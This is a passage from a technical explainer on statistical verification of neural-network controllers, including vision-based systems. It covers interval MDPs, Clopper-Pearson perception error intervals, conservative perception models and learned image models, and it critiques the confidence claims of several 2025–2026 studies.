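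To check an existing network, the analyst would again treat it as the only action. If the network has Lipschitz constant $L_\pi$, and the dynamics have Lipschitz constants $L_X$ in the state and $L_U$ in the input, then the combined system has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L_X + L_U L_\pi$. This bound doesn't apply to networks that switch abruptly between a few actions, unless the analyst first splits the regions by action.

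Sampling $f$ directly requires switching the noise off, which is possible in a simulator but not on a real machine. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025) remove this requirement in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*. They use observations of a state, an input and the noisy state that followed, and assume that the Lipschitz bound holds for each fixed value of the noise. Each observed next state then has a small box around it that contains the next states the same noise would have produced from nearby states. The program counts how many of these boxes lie inside a target and how many touch it.

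Both methods still need a valid $L$ as input. If the true value is 2 instead of 0.5, the next states in the example range from 0.3 to 0.7, and the counts are wrong no matter how many samples there are. Estimating $L$ from observations requires further assumptions about how smooth the dynamics are, so the stated confidence covers noise in the data but not an error in $L$.

### Why a box of pixels does not help

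Many controllers get information about the state only from camera images. A network verifier could in principle bound such a controller's output over a box of images, defined by a lowest and a highest brightness for each pixel. However, it is hard to find a box that corresponds to a region of states.

Photographs of a car taken from every position in a region form a thin, curved set in a space with one dimension per pixel, which is 1,024 dimensions even for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels. The smallest box around this set also contains many other images, because each pixel in the box can vary independently of the others. If the car is dark, the road is light, and every pixel that shows the car in one photograph shows bare road in another, the box contains an image of an empty road, as well as images with half a car or random speckle. A sound bound over the box must include the network's outputs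 for all of these images, so it may allow almost any output.

Researchers have therefore either measured how often the vision network errs in each region or replaced the camera with a learned model that computes an image from the state.

### Perception errors as intervals

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* uses the first approach. Its main example is a car in a valley that must rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to climb a hill. One network estimates the car's position from a noisy image. A second network receives this estimate and the true speed, and pushes the car left, right or not at all.

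The construction divides position and speed into 1,008 tiles and the error of the position estimate into 11 bins, each 0.1 wide. For every tile, the researchers collected 100 images with their position estimates and counted how many errors fell into each bin. Clopper-Pearson intervals turn these counts into lower and upper limits on each bin's probability. If 10 of the 100 errors fall into one bin, the interval is [0.034, 0.213], allowing a 5 percent chance per tile that the limits are wrong. For each tile and error bin, the program then computes which tiles the car can reach next. The interval MDP has about 23,000 transitions and took about five minutes to build.

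The guaranteed probability of reaching the goal at position 0.45 within 200 steps is 0.9991, both from position 0.2 at speed 0.07 and from position 0.3 at speed 0.06. In both cases the car is already on the final climb at or near top speed, so these starts are much easier than standing still in the valley. The model included every transition that occurred in simulated runs, but about four in five of its transitions never occurred in those runs, which suggests that its bounds are loose for longer drives.

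Three details of the published procedure weaken its stated confidence of 95 percent:

- The correction covers the 11 bins of a single tile. A correction for all 11,088 combinations of tile and bin would widen the interval in the example to [0.015, 0.296].
- The printed algorithm creates intervals only for error bins that occur in the data, although an empty bin can have an upper limit of 0.059 even with the smaller correction.
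- The program computes the next tiles only from the corners of each tile and error bin, so it may miss a successor if the network chooses another action in between.

### Accuracy that changes within a region

The counts also describe only the images taken in a tile, while the error probability may vary within the tile. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*. They call a model conservative if the lowest probability of safety that it allows is no higher than the true one. This is equivalent to a sound upper bound on the probability of failure.

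One method abstracts an automatic braking system that acts when a network detects an obstacle. It divides the distance to the obstacle into bins and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection probability in each bin, corrected for the number of bins. It then fits a logistic regression curve to all the data, measures how much the curve rises or falls within each bin, and extends that bin's interval by that amount at both ends.

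One of their test cases has a known detection probability, $1/(1 + e^{0.1(x-35)})$ at a distance of $x$ metres. Over the bin from 30 to 40 metres, it falls from 0.62 to 0.38. With many samples spread evenly over the bin, the interval might be [0.48, 0.52], which contains the average probability but not the probability at most distances. Extending the interval at each end by 0.24, the change in probability across the bin, gives [0.24, 0.76], which contains the probability at every distance in the bin. This works because the average lies between the extremes, so neither extreme can be further from it than the total change within the bin.

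Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the whole model is then conservative with the chosen confidence if the true detection probability varies within each bin by no more than the fitted curve does. They report that this assumption largely held in their experiments, but leave its theoretical analysis to future work.

The main test used the driving simulator CARLA and the object detector YOLO11. First, 500 drives at 6 metres per second produced 181,000 detection results. The brake then operated in another 500 drives, which began 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second, and 330 of these ended in a collision. The safety range from the full method contained the observed rate for every bin width. Without the extension, the range contained the observed rate only for narrow bins, and the range from a model built from raw frequencies without confidence intervals never did.

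The Clopper-Pearson formula assumes independent trials, but consecutive frames from one drive look almost alike, so 181,000 frames contain less information than 181,000 independent trials. Lasting conditions such as fog also cause a problem in operation, because both perception models draw a new error at every step. If a detector misses the obstacle in 10 percent of images, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.00001 when the misses are independent, but 0.1 when they come from fog that lasts for the whole drive. As with a policy's memory, the analyst can add the weather to the state, but this requires more regions and more samples.

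### Checking a new environment

Error-probability intervals measured in clear weather may be wrong in rain. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* includes a test for whether the old model still fits a new environment. The researchers collect data there and compute, for each tile, how plausible it is that the new error probabilities lie within the old intervals.

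The Bayesian calculation starts by treating all error distributions as equally likely, then updates this assumption with the new counts. It draws many candidate distributions from the result and computes the share that satisfies the tile's intervals. Suppose the old model puts the probability of a correct estimate between 0.80 and 0.95. If 45 of 50 new estimates are correct, about 92 percent of the candidates fit. If only 30 are correct, fewer than one in 1,000 do.

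The score for the whole system is the median over all tiles. In a simulated task where an agent moves towards a waypoint whose position it estimates imprecisely, four data sets from the original environment scored between 0.65 and 0.78. Ten environments with a constant error added to the estimates all scored 0.0000. As the added error increased from 2.45 to 3.00 units, the agent's success rate fell from 51 percent to 3 percent.

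These cases were easy to tell apart. The researchers left out smaller shifts because the success rates there did not clearly contradict the model. They tested shifted environments only in the waypoint task. For the car in the valley, they checked new data with the same image noise as before. One sample image with five times that noise produced a position error of 0.58, which is outside the model's error range.

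The median also does not support the theorem that accompanies the test. The safety bound carries over only if the error probabilities fit the intervals in all tiles at once, and a median of 0.78 means that half the tiles score 0.78 or lower. The researchers prefer the median to the minimum because a tile with few new samples gets a low score even when nothing has changed. But even the minimum would overstate the probability that all tiles fit at once. With 576 tiles, as in the waypoint task, a score of 0.999 in every tile gives a joint probability of only $0.999^{576} \approx 0.56$.

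An analyst with enough new data can instead compute new intervals from it and solve the model again. This gives a bound for the new environment with an ordinary confidence level.

### Bounding a learned image model

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) train a small network to generate the camera image from the state and a few additional inputs, each representing a physical condition such as lighting. A region of states and a range of conditions together form a low-dimensional box. A verifier can propagate this box through the image model, the controller and the dynamics in sequence, so it only has to consider images that the model can generate.

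The method divides the start states into cells and, for each cell, proves that it is safe under every combination of conditions or finds a run from it that fails. It builds no interval MDP and computes no probabilities. Like any yes-or-no analysis, it counts a cell as unsafe even if the failing run requires extremely rare lighting. But the proof allows any sequence of conditions, including a constant one, so it covers fog that lasts for the whole drive.

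They tested the procedure on an emergency brake with a grid of 10,000 start cells:

| Image model | Proved safe | Failing run found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, from an earlier study | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, their own | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

An earlier verifier had left 3,868 of the greyscale cells undecided. Almost all the undecided colour cells are ones the procedure had not yet analysed. The colour result applies to a simpler vision network than the original benchmark's, whose attention layers are harder to bound.

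The approach could be combined with an interval MDP if the analyst knew how likely each range of lighting is. The verifier's sets of next states would then give transition intervals by the same rule as for noise pieces. These probabilities would again have to come from data.

### When the samples come from another setting

The main objection to all these methods is that samples from one setting prove nothing about another. Samari and colleagues describe the field's central challenge as making conclusions from finite data hold for unseen cases, but in the statistical methods "unseen" means new draws from the same source. Clopper-Pearson intervals therefore don't account for conditions missing from the data, such as a dirty lens or a different road surface.

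The vision study accepts the objection and proposes to measure the fit with new data, which works for changes that have already been sampled but not for future ones, such as new weather. Cleaveland and colleagues guarantee safety only for the system that produced their data. Akinwande and colleagues write that their guarantees hold for the image model and apply to reality only as far as the model is faithful to it. On held-out simulated colour frames, their model scored 0.823 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.489 for an earlier image model. But no theorem connects such a score to the controller's behaviour, and they have not yet trained the model on images from a real camera.

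If the analyst assumes that the error probabilities change by at most $\delta$ per step, the earlier rule for modelling errors applies, and the bound loosens by at most $k\delta$ over $k$ steps. For the car in the valley, a change of 0.001 per step would lower the guarantee over 200 steps from 0.9991 to 0.7991, and a change of 0.005 per step would leave no guarantee.
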